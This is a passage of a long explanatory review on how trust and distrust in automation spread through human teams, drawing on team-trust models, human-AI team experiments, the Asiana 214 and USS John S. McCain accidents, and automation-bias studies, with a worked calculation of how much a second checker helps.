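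The model also assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully and as a single number. The participants had a reason to be honest, since their bonus depended on the pair's joint accuracy. Officers on a ship's bridge don't give their trust in the autopilot as a number. One may say that it has been a bit odd lately, and the captain has to guess how much doubt that expresses. Officers may also overstate their trust to please a captain who likes the system. If the officer in the earlier example has a trust of 0.3 but reports 0.7, the captain's trust rises to 0.62 instead of falling to 0.54. Guo and colleagues expect people to reach agreement more slowly when they have a motive to mislead, and leave that case for later research.

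### Whose opinion counts

In the model, the more a listener trusts the person making a report, the more the report influences the listener. Friends should therefore influence each other more than strangers do. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) tested this with 64 participants, some paired with a friend and some with a stranger. Over 15 sessions, they looked for threats with two drones of different reliability. The drones offered suggestions, and the participants made the final decisions.

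Trust in the drones passed between partners in both groups. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but the amount of trust in the drones that passed between partners did not differ significantly between the groups. With only 32 pairs, the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Still, the result fits the model poorly if c stands for trust in general. If friends trusted each other at 0.9 and strangers at 0.6, for example, the same disagreement about a drone should have added one and a half times as much to a friend's totals as to a stranger's.

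*You, Me, and the AI* (2025), by Erengin and colleagues, reports two studies of how a human teammate affects someone's trust in an AI teammate. In the first, an online experiment, people with work experience judged how trustworthy an AI without a body was. The second gave participants incentives and observed how they behaved towards an AI with a body. In both, the teammate's view of the AI, or behaviour towards it, strongly predicted the participant's own. This relationship disappeared when participants considered the teammate less trustworthy.

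The two results are compatible if the kind of trust matters. You may trust a friend because they wish you well, which tells you little about whether they can judge a drone. Mayer and colleagues call these two grounds for trust benevolence and ability. Guo and colleagues asked about the partner's ability to rate drones accurately, which is closer to the kind of trust used in their formula. There may also be a threshold of perceived competence above which a partner's opinion counts fully and friendship adds nothing. In the model, by contrast, influence shrinks gradually as c falls. This matters a great deal in practice for a crew, because if friendliness carried influence, the most popular member would spread opinions best, whether or not they understood the machine.

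The behaviour study by Erengin and colleagues also gives reason to think that trust and distrust can spread through visible behaviour. But the study was observational, so teammates may have behaved alike partly because they were watching the same AI do the same things.

For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had each worked in a three-member human-AI team. They asked how the interviewees had reacted when a teammate spread trust or distrust of an AI member. The accounts suggest that trust and distrust can spread faster when they come from a trustworthy teammate. In some cases the teammate spreading trust or distrust was itself an AI, so a crew may hear one machine's assessment of another. Interviews are good at revealing reasons that people are aware of, but less good at detecting influence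 that people did not notice or would rather not admit.

In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 participants played a resource allocation game with an AI and a confederate who had learned to express high, neutral or low trust in the AI. Lower trust went with more mirroring of words, which the paper treats as a response to uncertainty. If that holds for crews, members may sound most alike when they are unsure of the machine, so similar language does not necessarily show that an opinion has passed from one person to another. Their wording might also serve as a real-time indicator of distrust.

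### Why distrust may travel further than trust

The influence described so far occurs within a single team. In *If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 40 participants in linked teams, each with two humans and one AI. The participants, who were in different parts of the United States, flew simulated reconnaissance missions in the remotely piloted aircraft test bed. They could form a view of an AI from their own dealings with it, from a teammate, or from members of another team.

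Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and between teams. Trust and distrust developed through direct interaction with the AI within a team, while word of mouth mattered more between teams and mainly spread distrust. Participants also trusted their own team more than other teams, and trusted the person spreading an opinion more if that person was on their own team.

The two settings probably differ because people who work with the AI every few minutes can compare a complaint with what they see, while people who hear about it from another team have to decide whether to believe the speaker. Favouring their own team should then give people some protection against outside rumours, but it would also lead them to discount justified warnings.

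Distrust could outweigh trust for several reasons. People may give bad news more weight, which would appear in the Trust Inference and Propagation model as an f̂ larger than ŝ. Even if these two gains were equal, a failure would arithmetically shift trust more than a success when the machine's record is mostly good. And if people expect a machine to work, they learn more from a teammate's report that it failed than from a report that it worked. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and it was small. If all the humans were participants, the 40 people formed only ten linked pairs of teams, and the members of each pair influenced one another by design.

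Whether easily spread distrust is harmful depends on how reliable the machine is. If a navigation system has started to drift, a rumour that travels quickly between ships is valuable. If one crew had a bad week with a reliable system, the same rumour leads crews that never saw a failure to under-rely on it. They may then use it too little to gain the experience that would correct them. Spreading distrust may also change crews' opinions more than their results. Duan's publication list includes a paper under review titled *(Dis)Trust Contagion Without Performance Contagion*, which would be another case of attitudes spreading further than behaviour.

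### Whether talking brings a crew to agreement

The pairs with two drones drew closer together over 15 sessions. Renata and Lee (2026), in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, dispute the expectation that a crew that talks for months will agree even better. They point out that the studies behind this expectation typically last hours or days, while a space crew may live with the same automation for years.

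Renata and Lee built an agent-based simulation of how each team member's trust in automation changes, with some randomness in what happens. Earlier models considered only a person's past interactions with the automation, but theirs also includes conversations between team members and the way they take turns. The simulated members' trust did not converge to similar values over time, and it could diverge both within and between teams.

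Renata and Lee call this behaviour contingent, meaning that small early disturbances can lead to quite different endpoints. Under convergent behaviour, small disturbances fade and similar teams end up in similar places. For example, one of two identical crews might see the autopilot fail on its first night. If their behaviour is convergent, the crews should be hard to tell apart a year later. If it is contingent, that crew might still be arguing about the autopilot, for instance because the member who saw the failure has avoided using it ever since.

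Guo and colleagues' proof does not rule this out. It guarantees that each person's trust settles, but not that two people settle at the same value, as the captain at 0.84 and the officer at 0.76 showed. The models do differ, however. Guo and colleagues' equations have a single endpoint for each pair of people and robot, so an unlucky first night would eventually stop affecting their trust. To get that result, they assumed that the robot's reliability and the trust between teammates stay constant and that people report after every interaction. A crew in which two members fall out, or stop discussing the autopilot, breaks those assumptions.

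The evidence for divergence comes from a simulation, although Renata and Lee say that its behaviour is consistent with data from human subjects. Nobody has yet followed enough actual crews for long enough to know how common divergence is among them. Renata and Lee suggest remedying it with structured debriefs or shared displays of how the automation has performed.

Even when talking produces agreement, the agreement may not be accurate. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, proves a simple version of this. If people repeatedly move their trust towards one another's, and everyone has the same total influence, the differences between them never grow and their average stays the same. The crew with trust of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 has an average of 0.8. If all three move halfway to the average, they reach 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and the average is still 0.8. More rounds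 bring everyone closer to 0.8, which is accurate only if the system warrants that much trust.

Crew members don't all have equal influence, however. Suppose one of the trusting members is the captain, and the other two each move halfway towards the captain's view. Their trust levels become 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7, and the average rises to 0.9 although the machine has done nothing. Biswas found a similar effect in a simulation of 400 agents on a network. When agents passed on their beliefs about an AI, giving the best-connected agents high initial trust raised the group's final trust from 0.530 to 0.549, and giving them low initial trust lowered it to 0.455.

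The effect almost disappeared when agents observed the results of their neighbours' experiences with the AI instead of adopting their opinions. Final trust was then 0.516 with trusting agents in the best-connected positions and 0.513 without them. Evidence about the AI kept bringing agents' trust back in line with its actual quality. Similarly, a ship's officer who says "it was half a mile out at two o'clock" instead of "I don't trust it" gives the captain useful evidence, even if the captain thinks the officer worries too much. Partners in the two-drone experiment could share only opinions, because they exchanged trust ratings and never saw the other drone's score.

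### Seeing others accept what the machine produces

Biswas also used the simulation to study visible behaviour. At each of 100 steps, an agent faces a task and can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check the answer. Checking takes effort, but only checking shows for certain whether the AI was right. An agent who accepts an answer unchecked receives a vaguer signal that tends to make the AI look better than it is.

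Biswas then lets agents see whether their neighbours accepted the AI's answers unchecked. The more of them did, the more attractive it becomes to do the same. If U is the attraction of accepting an answer unchecked, the rule is

new U = U + s × π

where π is the share of neighbours who accepted an answer unchecked at the previous step, giving more influential neighbours more weight. Here s is the strength of what Biswas calls social proof (it is unrelated to the s in Guo and colleagues' model). The agents choose between options by comparing their attractions, and small differences matter a lot. With s = 0.3 and every neighbour accepting unchecked, the odds that an agent accepts the answer rather than checking it rise about twentyfold.

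When Biswas raised s from 0 to 0.6 for a weak AI on hard tasks, the share of tasks on which agents checked the AI fell from 29% to 0.2%. Their over-reliance score, which counts unchecked acceptance of wrong and partly wrong answers, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The AI had not changed, and the agents were no less able. They also did not need to trust the AI more, because the rule makes accepting its answers more attractive regardless of what they think of those answers.

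A simplified version of the mathematics predicts that, under some conditions, checking collapses suddenly and does not recover even after the pressure eases. In the full simulation, checking declined smoothly instead, which Biswas attributes partly to differences between agents. A gradual decline would be harder for a crew to notice because there is no particular day when anyone stops checking.

Biswas compared three ways to restore checking, starting from s = 0.3. Regret in the table is how much worse the agents' choices were than the best ones available to them.

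| Change to the simulation | Share of tasks checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Agents also see when neighbours check | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Social proof weakened to 60% of its strength | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Checking takes a quarter of the effort | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Making checks visible worked best by far, while making them easier did not reduce regret. But the comparison favours visibility, because Biswas set the influence of seeing a neighbour check at 1.0, more than three times the influence of seeing a neighbour accept. With weaker settings, the recovery was only partial.

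No people took part in the simulation, so the collapse follows from the assumption that seeing others accept an answer makes accepting it more attractive. Biswas presents the results as hypotheses for experiments, and there are specific reasons to doubt that they apply to crews. The 400 agents have no assigned roles, while a crew may include somebody whose job is to check. A watch officer who sees the captain accept a position without appearing to check it may decide to look more carefully, a response the simulation has no rule for. The officer may also assume that the captain has already checked. Agents in the simulation see correctly what their neighbours did, but an officer on a real bridge cannot tell by watching whether the captain has silently checked the position.

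## What crew members know in common about their automation

An officer who cannot see whether the captain has checked the ship's position has to infer it from other knowledge, such as how the navigation system behaves, what it is doing now and whose job it is to check. A mental model is a person's understanding of how something behaves, which they use to explain what it has just done and predict what it will do next. When crew members have similar mental models of their task, equipment and roles, they have a shared mental model.

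Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse developed the idea of shared mental models in the early 1990s to explain how expert teams coordinate under time pressure with very little talk. They proposed that team members share enough knowledge to expect the same events, so each can provide what a colleague needs before being asked. Their knowledge doesn't have to be identical. A lookout doesn't need to know the autopilot's menus, but does need to know that the autopilot won't steer around a fishing boat.

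### A crew can agree and be wrong

Similarity is how closely the members' models match one another, and accuracy is how closely they match the actual system. Suppose three crew members each answer ten true-or-false questions about their autopilot. In one crew, all three get the same six right and the same four wrong. They agree on every question, so their similarity is 100%, but their accuracy is only 60%. In another crew, each member gets eight right and no two members miss the same question. Their accuracy is 80%, but any two of them disagree on four questions, so their similarity is 60%.

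The second crew is better off as long as its members talk. At least two of the three are right on every question, so a majority vote would give them ten correct answers. Talking won't correct the first crew's four errors, because all its members share them. A member who has doubts and asks a colleague will hear the same wrong answer and may take it as confirmation.

Trust in a machine depends on what people expect it to do, so a false belief shared by a whole crew can lead everyone to trust the machine too much or too little at the same time. The crew then has no one who doubts the belief and would look for errors.

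### What a crew needs to know about its automation

Four kinds of knowledge matter most for trust:

- **The current mode.** Many ship autopilots can either follow a planned route or just hold a compass heading. If the officer switches from route to heading and the captain doesn't notice, the captain will still trust the machine to make the next turn. That trust was accurate a minute earlier, and the machine is as reliable as it ever was.
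- **What it will do next.** A crew member who doesn't expect the autopilot to turn at a waypoint may mistake the turn for a fault and override a machine that was right.
- **Its limits.** A safety function may work in one mode and not in another. People who have only ever seen it work are likely to count on it everywhere.
- **Who holds control.** If the captain thinks the officer is steering and the officer thinks the autopilot is, each is relying on something that isn't steering the ship.

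For knowledge to be common, crew members must each have it and know that the others have it too. If the captain and the officer both notice that the autopilot has changed mode, but neither knows that the other noticed, each may stay silent, believing that the other is unaware or is already dealing with it. Airlines try to make this knowledge common through callouts, in which one pilot announces a mode change and the other confirms it.

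### Knowledge in heads or in conversation

Nancy Cooke, whose research group developed the drone simulator described earlier, argues that a team's thinking is an activity rather than a body of knowledge its members share. In the theory of interactive team cognition, which she and her colleagues set out in 2013, this thinking takes place as members ask, tell, correct and prompt one another in a particular situation. Researchers should therefore observe the whole team at work instead of testing its members separately and combining their scores. Results from the simulator partly motivated the theory, because teams there kept improving with practice while their members' scores on knowledge tests barely changed.

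The two views explain the same failure differently. If a captain doesn't know that the autopilot has changed mode, a proponent of shared mental models would look for a gap in what the captain knew about modes. Cooke would ask what the captain and the officer should have told each other, and why they didn't.

Observing ordinary crews is unlikely to show whether shared models or interaction matters more, because crews that know more in common probably also talk differently. An experiment would have to vary one and hold the other constant. Researchers could train crews to the same standard, have the automation change mode unexpectedly, and let only half of the crews talk. The silent crews should cope nearly as well as the others if coping depends mainly on shared models, and much worse if it depends mainly on interaction. Every member would need to see the same display, because silent crews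 that lacked basic information would struggle under either theory.

Another test would be to replace one crew member with a stranger who has the same score on every measure of knowledge. This should cause little disruption under the shared-model view, but under Cooke's view the crew would lose a pattern of interaction and have to build a new one.

Demir and colleagues analysed message logs and found that teams with more tightly coupled messaging recovered from fewer of the pilot's failures, so regular interaction is not enough. Cooke's theory can accommodate this result because it holds that good teams change how they communicate when the situation changes. But that flexibility makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers specify in advance which pattern of communication counts as good.

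### An emergency-response team with one or two AI members

Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022) studied shared models, communication and trust together in three-member teams. Some teams were all human, while others had one or two AI members. The teams worked in NeoCITIES, an emergency-response simulation in which members must coordinate to allocate scarce resources within a set time. The researchers combined measurements with participants' accounts.

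*Let's Think Together!* reports that team cognition developed similarly in human-AI and all-human teams, building up over repeated rounds and faster with communication. Messages about actions and explicit statements of shared goals helped human-AI teams in particular. A likely reason is that people assume a human colleague has roughly the same goals as they do, but can't assume this of software until somebody states them.

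People in the human-AI teams trusted their AI teammates less and felt that their teams shared less understanding. However, the similarity of their mental models was inconsistent rather than uniformly low. A crew's sense of how much understanding it shares may therefore be a poor guide to how much it actually shares. The lower trust also contrasts with the result from Georganta and Ulfert's three-person teams, in which a person played the AI and the trust gap was not significant.

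The study is relevant to both theories but doesn't show which is right. Communication helped teams develop their understanding, as Cooke would expect, but it may have done so by giving members more similar mental models. The team with two AI members has only one human, so any measure of similarity within it has to compare a person's knowledge with a program's, and it isn't clear that the same questions measure the same thing in both.

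A companion experiment, *I See You*, used the same simulation and varied how much spatial awareness the teams had. All-human teams performed worse than teams with AI members, and teams with more than one AI performed best. More spatial awareness tended to go with more similar mental models in human-AI teams and less similar ones in all-human teams. This difference between the team types was statistically significant, but the effect within each type was inconclusive, so this is only weak evidence that the information a crew needs depends on whether it includes AI members.

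Participants in *I See You* also said that high spatial awareness gave them a quicker start, made their shared models more accurate and helped them understand the AI. These are self-reports, and a crew that shared a false belief would also call its model accurate. *Teamwork in human-machine teaming* (Funke, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) suggests that what governs human teamwork will probably govern human-machine teamwork too, but says the research needed to establish this is still at an early stage.

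### Asiana 214: what the autothrottle would do

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The main official account is *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

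Three pilots were in the cockpit. The pilot flying, who controlled the flight path, was an experienced captain in training on the 777. The pilot monitoring, who was there to watch and cross-check, was a 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer sat behind them as an observer. The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down at the correct angle, was out of service. Outside a simulator, the pilot flying had never flown a visual approach in the 777 without a glideslope.

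The autothrottle was central to the accident. It can move the engines' thrust levers to maintain a chosen speed, but only in speed mode. In HOLD mode, its motors have no power and the levers stay where the pilot leaves them.

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected a mode called "flight level change", apparently forgetting that he had set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the automation began to climb. The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD. The table follows the NTSB's timeline, which the pilot James Albright reproduces in a case study of the accident.

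| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 84 | The pilot flying selects flight level change and does not announce it |
| 77 | The autothrottle goes into HOLD |
| 35 | At 500 feet, speed is on target at 137 knots, but the engines are idling |
| 18 | At about 200 feet, speed has fallen to about 120 knots |
| 11 | At 124 feet and 114 knots, an alert sounds |
| 7 | The pilot monitoring says "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
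| 2 | The pilot monitoring calls for a go-around, meaning an abandoned landing |

The mode display showed the word HOLD, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. The pilot monitoring was probably dealing with the flaps when the pilot flying selected flight level change.

The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, which displays steering guidance. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both off on a visual approach and then turning the pilot monitoring's back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off at once would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, which would have maintained 137 knots. Both pilots told investigators that the pilot monitoring had followed this practice, but the aircraft's recorder showed that he turned off only the pilot flying's flight director.

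#### What the pilots believed

The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on. He thought it would take over again after he moved the levers by hand, and would add power by itself if the aircraft became too slow. He compared this last function to a protection on the Airbus he had flown before. The 777 did have such a function, but it didn't work in HOLD mode. He told investigators that he was not confident in his understanding of the 777's automation and needed to study more.

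The record contains less about what the pilot monitoring and the observer expected. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator, said the crew believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*). When the pilot monitoring saw 120 knots at about 200 feet, he thought the autothrottle might not be working, but it was working as designed.

Similar misunderstandings were common at the airline. The NTSB asked other Asiana instructors what the autothrottle would do in a similar situation. One, who had flown a check flight with the pilot monitoring, wrongly said it would stay in speed mode. Another, who had flown a training flight with him, didn't know. Two others, who had flown training flights with the pilot flying, correctly said it would go into HOLD. The chief pilot knew that HOLD offered no protection against low speed, and thought the airline's 777 pilots knew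 it too, although their training course did not cover it. The ground instructor who taught the pilot flying had apparently mentioned the problem in class, but called it an "anomaly".

This makes it hard to say whether a callout would have prevented the accident. If the pilot flying had said "flight level change", the pilot monitoring might have looked at the display and seen HOLD a few seconds later. But he would also have needed to know what HOLD meant, and two people who had flown with him on check or training flights did not know when the autothrottle would enter it. The crew both missed a message and held a false belief, so each theory can explain part of the accident.

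The last 18 seconds show that crew members can each notice a problem without establishing that they all know about it. The pilot monitoring and the observer each recalled noticing the low speed at around 200 feet, and the pilot flying noticed it around then or somewhat later. The pilot monitoring said "it's low", which the pilot flying acknowledged, but nobody mentioned speed for about ten seconds. Each of the two main pilots believed the other was responsible for starting a go-around. The pilot monitoring saw 120 knots about seven seconds before the last moment at which a go-around would probably have worked.

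#### What the investigators attributed to trust

The NTSB attributed one of the crew's failures, poor monitoring of airspeed, to "expectancy, increased workload, fatigue, and automation reliance". Its statement of probable cause does not mention reliance or trust. The statement lists as contributing factors the complexity of the automation and its poor description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. The investigators also traced the loss of speed control to the "faulty mental model" that the pilot flying had of the automation.

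The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that the pilots "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand", according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Robert Sumwalt, another board member, dissented in part, giving most weight to expectancy and arguing that misunderstandings of the autothrottle were fairly common. In 2010, a test pilot who had 500 hours in the 777 and worked for the US aviation regulator was alarmed when the almost identical autothrottle of a Boeing 787 did not maintain speed in HOLD. Albright doubts that over-reliance was the problem and points instead to poor understanding of the automation and weak skills in visual approaches.

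The crew over-relied on the autothrottle, because they left it unchecked when it was doing nothing. It is less clear whether they trusted the 777's automation too much in general. The pilot flying doubted his own understanding of it, and Asiana's policy emphasised using it fully, so some of the reliance may have come from the airline. But his trust was not specific enough. It would have been correct for the autothrottle in speed mode, but he extended it to a mode that did not control speed.

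### USS John S. McCain: who was steering

The US Navy destroyer John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew distrusted the automation and misunderstood who had control of it.

The ship had received a touch-screen system for steering and speed the year before. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the system issued alerts on 63 occasions that August. Most concerned the steering, and the crew quickly fixed most of them. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had lost faith in the system. He had discussed it with two other captains, and all three thought its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. This looks like distrust spreading between crews by word of mouth, though each captain may have reached that view alone.

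At around 4:35 in the morning, after another false alarm, Sanchez ordered the helmsman to put the system into backup manual mode. He believed this gave him more direct control, but it also removed a safeguard. In normal mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering could pass from one to the other. In backup mode, sailors at one station could take over steering without agreement from those at the other. This was meant to let sailors steer from elsewhere if an attack destroyed the bridge.

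Under the normal procedure, neither sailor could give or take the steering without the other knowing, so it was common knowledge who had control. In backup mode, the only sign of a transfer was a small box of green text on each screen that named the station in control.

#### Three minutes on the bridge

At 5:19, Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, he ordered the helmsman to keep steering while a sailor at the next station, the lee helm, took over the speed. This unplanned change confused the watch team, and steering control also moved to the lee helm while they were making it.

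How this happened is still uncertain. The NTSB concluded that somebody probably took the steering from the lee helm by mistake. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and a third sailor all denied touching anything that could have transferred it, but the system's logs showed no malfunction.

The helmsman turned the wheel, got no response and called out "loss of steering". He had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to keep the ship on course. The transfer had centred it, so the ship began to drift left.

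A second misunderstanding made the turn much sharper. The boatswain's mate, who supervised both sailors, had been transferring control of the two propeller shafts one at a time when the emergency interrupted him, and the transfer left the throttles working independently. When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman reduced only the left throttle. The right shaft kept driving the ship at 20 knots for another 68 seconds and pushed it round to the left, towards the tanker.

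Sailors at another station, aft steering, eventually regained control of the rudder but first moved it briefly the wrong way. The ships collided three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

#### What each person believed

The helmsman, who had steered the ship alone only six times before that watch, believed the steering had failed. The lee helmsman did not realise that he had control of the steering. He remembered ticking the box that joins the two throttles, but the logs showed they stayed separate. Sanchez had ordered only speed control to be transferred and didn't know the steering had gone with it. He recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudder at zero while the ship swung left. His second in command remembered wondering why they were turning.

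The helmsman called out at once, as he had been trained to do, but his call led the rest of the bridge team to accept his mistaken belief. They looked for a fault in equipment that was working, and nobody identified the station that had control. This is a problem for any theory that treats good communication as enough, because a clear message can spread a false belief faster than a vague one.

Better shared knowledge could still have let the crew recover. The NTSB concluded, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker, that pressing one emergency button at the console would have restored control of the steering and probably prevented the collision. The US Navy found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had proper training in operating the console during a steering emergency. ProPublica reconstructed the controls and found that the Navy's manual didn't fully describe how to split steering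 and speed between stations in backup mode, and didn't mention the button for joining the throttles.

#### What the investigators attributed to distrust

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* does not mention trust or distrust in any of its 27 findings. It gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor because that mode allowed one station to take control of the steering. gCaptain reported that the Navy blamed the collision mainly on "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", together with poor knowledge of the console.

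Miller and colleagues link Sanchez's choice of mode to distrust, based on his statements to investigators. Distrust is a plausible reason for the choice, but it alone did not make the choice dangerous. With dozens of alerts in a month, he had good grounds to doubt the system, even if most of the alerts were false. His mistake was to avoid automated functions he found too complex by relying on a backup mode whose risks neither he nor his crew understood.

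## Dividing the work and checking the automation

On Asiana 214 and the John S. McCain, several people could have noticed that the automation was not doing what someone thought it was. Crews divide their work partly so that someone can catch such mistakes. One person operates the vehicle while another watches both that person and the machine.

### Roles in a cockpit and on a bridge

When an airliner's autopilot is on, it moves the controls while the pilot flying chooses its modes and targets and supervises it. Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance quoted in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017), the pilot flying is still "always engaged in flying the aircraft" and should hand over control before doing anything distracting. Both pilots are responsible for the aircraft's path and energy (roughly, its speed and height),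 which the pilot flying manages and the pilot monitoring watches. The guidance does not specify which pilot should give priority to navigation, so both supervise the same automation at once, with overlapping duties.

Ship's officers mostly take turns on watch. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a typical arrangement, in which one officer ran the bridge for four hours before another took over. One or two sailors, called quartermasters, steered or kept a lookout as needed. The autopilot steered while the officer watched the radar and marked the ship's position on a chart every hour. The master, or captain, telephoned or visited the bridge two to four times in each watch. Much of the checking on a ship therefore happens in sequence, when the master or the next officer reviews what the previous officer did.

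Companies that want smaller crews would remove some of these checks, so it matters how many of the machine's errors a second person catches.

### Omission and commission errors

Researchers use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking about it. This tendency can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing an event because the automation did not report it, as when a navigation system gives no warning of shallow water and the officer sails on without looking at the depth reading. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the automation although other information contradicts it, as when the system recommends a turn towards a rock that is plain on the radar and the officer makes the turn.

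People also miss things without automation, so Skitka's *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, first compares people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed one button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed others when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

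The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. The aid was still worth having, because students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They over-relied on it even though they underestimated its reliability, which a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed.

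### Adding a second person

Skitka then tested whether a partner would help, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. One member of each pair, chosen at random, was the pilot, who did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The other was the co-pilot. Both were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilot also tried to solve as many as possible of 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Over four flights, the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

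The experiment also tested two remedies, training and a prompt to verify. In training, a third of the crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and another third learned that they must. The rest also learned that they must check, and were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

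On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each type. These averages combine pairs and individuals, which the report does not separate, but having a second person made no significant difference to either type of error. The word "Verify" made no difference either. Training about the two errors reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.31 for crews who learned only that they must check and 3.84 for those who learned that they could check. It did not reduce omission errors. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports the same pattern.

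The experiment could have missed a small benefit from the second person, but it would probably have detected a large one. Omission errors had a standard deviation of 1.81, so with 48 crews of each size, the margin of error for the difference between pairs and individuals is about 0.7 errors. If co-pilots had missed events independently of their pilots and had always spoken up, an overall average of 1.85 errors would imply about 2.6 for individuals and 1.1 for pairs, a gap twice the margin of error.

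The arithmetic makes the result harder to interpret. The co-pilots may have failed to help because they were busy, or because people watch less carefully when somebody else is watching too. The experiment had no group of co-pilots without arithmetic, so it cannot separate these explanations. Real co-pilots are often busy as well, so the result may still be realistic, but it does not show that a person whose only task was checking would be useless. The pairs were also students with no experience as a crew, taking part for course credit.

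### Professional crews and later evidence

*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001), a companion study of professional airline crews in a NASA simulator, reports that automation bias persisted and that neither training nor prompts to verify had any effect. The study's summary compares the crews with "solo performers", but according to Skitka the simulation had no group of single pilots, so the comparison must be with people in earlier studies. The study therefore shows that professional crews make these errors, but not whether they make fewer than a pilot alone.

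In one event, the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed. Every pilot in an earlier single-pilot study shut down the healthy engine, but two of the crews in the 2001 study left it running. Both crews knew that no other instrument showed a fire. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, report that pilots tended to "remember" other signs of a fire that had never appeared, which they call phantom memory. Two pilots may remember the same sign of fire only because both expected it, so a second pilot's agreement is less useful as evidence.

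These crew studies are now about 25 years old. *Check the box!* (2023), a paper on AI in hiring, still cites the student experiment as evidence that crews are as prone to automation bias as individuals. More recent experiments have found the same errors in individuals using newer aids:

- *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.
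- In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), 120 medical students used a simulated prescribing system. They made commission errors at rates of 52% to 66%, depending on the task.
- In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people followed an aid's wrong recommendations 57% of the time and its correct ones 75% of the time. They were not following it blindly, but they did not catch most of its errors.

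The students in the crew experiment followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but people do not seem to have become much better at rejecting bad advice from machines.

### The mathematics of a second check

Suppose each of two people misses an event with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². But their misses may be related. The correlation between them, ρ, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both people always miss the same events.

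To find the chance that both miss, score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each person's score has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both people miss, minus p². The correlation is this covariance divided by the variance, so

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Participants in the pairs experiment missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce (1.85 out of six). The table uses p = 0.31 as an illustration, although that figure combines pairs and individuals.

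| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Chance that both miss | Expected misses out of six | Chance that the second person misses what the first has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.9 | 1.00 |

With independent misses, a second person prevents about two-thirds of the first person's misses. With fully correlated misses, the second person prevents none.

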